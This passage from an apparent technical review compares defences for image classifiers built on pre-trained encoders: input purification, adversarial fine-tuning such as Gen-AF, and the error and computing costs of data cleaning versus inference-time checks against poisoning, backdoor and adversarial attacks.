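They instead tried 19 simpler treatments, including blurring, added noise and JPEG compression, on a traffic-sign classifier built from an ImageNet encoder. Even with the treatments at their strongest settings, the AdvEncoder attack succeeded more than 40% of the time. The PAP attack succeeded more than 55% of the time after every treatment except Gaussian blur. Strong treatments also made the classifier much less accurate on ordinary images.

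JPEG compression worked well on training images poisoned by Bullseye Polytope. The results probably differ because those poisons need precise features to surround their target, whereas AdvEncoder and PAP succeed if the model gives any wrong answer, so they can still work after compression partly damages the alteration.

Mistakes in purification also matter more after deployment. Smoothing away a lesion in a patient's scan may change that patient's diagnosis, while the same mistake in a training scan only removes some information from one example among many. Purifying the target of a triggerless attack is also unlikely to help much, since the poisons can affect a whole region around the target.

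### Adversarial fine-tuning

Adversarial training prepares a model for altered inputs before anyone uses it. At each step, it searches for the small change to a training image that does the most damage, then trains the model to give the right answer anyway:

minimise over θ the average of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(h(x + δ), y)

Here θ is the model's weights, δ is the change to image x, ε limits the size of δ, and y is the correct label. The method is applied during training to defend against an attack that happens at inference time.

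This training works poorly if the encoder stays frozen. When Zhou and colleagues trained only the last layers this way, the AdvEncoder and PAP attacks still succeeded more than half the time on average, because the attacker had a copy of most of the model. Training the whole model improved robustness but made it noticeably less accurate on ordinary images, since the encoder lost some of what it had learned in pre-training.

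Their 2024 method, Gen-AF, is designed to avoid that loss in two stages. The first applies adversarial training to the whole model, with very small updates to the encoder and normal-sized ones to the classifier. An extra term in the training objective keeps clean images in roughly the same positions relative to one another in feature space. The second stage measures how much each layer contributes to robustness, freezes the important layers, and fine-tunes the rest on ordinary images to recover accuracy.

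Zhou and colleagues tested Gen-AF on encoders from ten pre-training methods and on six downstream datasets. They report high accuracy on ordinary and adversarial images, and say it also works against backdoors in the encoder. But Gen-AF updates the whole encoder, which requires more memory than many users of frozen encoders have. It also treats the training labels as correct, so it can't replace a search for mislabelled images.

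### What errors and computing time cost

Cleaning takes computing time once, before training, while an input check takes it for as long as the model is in use. T-Core took about 18 minutes to produce a trained model from 50,000 images. STRIP, using ten blends, added about 6 milliseconds to a prediction that normally took 4.6. That added time would total 18 minutes after about 180,000 inputs, though the two tests used different models and hardware.

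Zhang and colleagues warn that inference-time defences can require up to 100 times as much processing. This is true of the slowest ones, such as TeCo, which applies many kinds of distortion to each image. In the DetectViT tests, TeCo took between 1.8 and 4.3 seconds per image, while DetectViT took under 0.02 seconds on the same models. SCALE-UP made predictions only about 5% slower when the computer processed all the brightened copies together.

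The two kinds of defence also work with different information. A data filter can find groups of similar poisons by comparing hundreds of images and their labels. An input check usually has only one image and no label, but it can test how the finished model responds, and during a backdoor attack that image contains the trigger.

A false alarm during cleaning removes a clean image from the training set, which may be a serious loss if the class has only eight. After deployment, a false alarm instead means that someone may have to examine the input by hand. With 1,000 clean scans a day and a 1% false positive rate, about ten would be wrongly flagged each day, even if nobody attacks the system. At SCALE-UP's false positive rate in the BadNets test above, the number would be about 340.

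Missed attacks also have different consequences. If a filter misses too many poisoned samples, the model keeps the backdoor until someone repairs or replaces the model. If an input check misses a malicious image, that attack succeeds, and the attacker can try again with another image. A correct alarm warns the user that the model may have a backdoor, but Hou and colleagues stress that their check neither repairs the model nor recovers the input's true class.

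### When to use both

Cleaning may be enough for a hospital that trusts its encoder and uses only images from its own scanners, because outsiders would find it hard to insert a trigger or an adversarial example. Someone who uses a finished model through an online service can't clean its training data and has to rely on input checks.

Cleaning the training data and also checking inputs after deployment is easiest to justify when strangers can supply both the training images and the later inputs, or when the encoder's origin is uncertain. For example, an attacker may need only a limited set of public chest X-rays to prepare the dormant backdoor in *Poison-then-Hide* for use against a pneumonia detector.

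An input check can also catch some of what cleaning misses. Guo and colleagues tested SCALE-UP on a BadNets attack that poisoned only 0.4% of CIFAR-10, as might happen if a filter had removed most of the poisons. The backdoor worked less than 70% of the time, but when a triggered image did fool the model, SCALE-UP had a more than 95% chance of rating it more suspicious than a clean image.

That network was fully trained, though. With a frozen encoder, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC performed so badly that adding either one would probably cause more trouble than it prevented. Before relying on any input check, a user could train a test copy of the model with their own trigger and measure how many triggered and clean images the check flags. Failing this test would be a good reason not to use the check, though a pass wouldn't prove that it works against other triggers.
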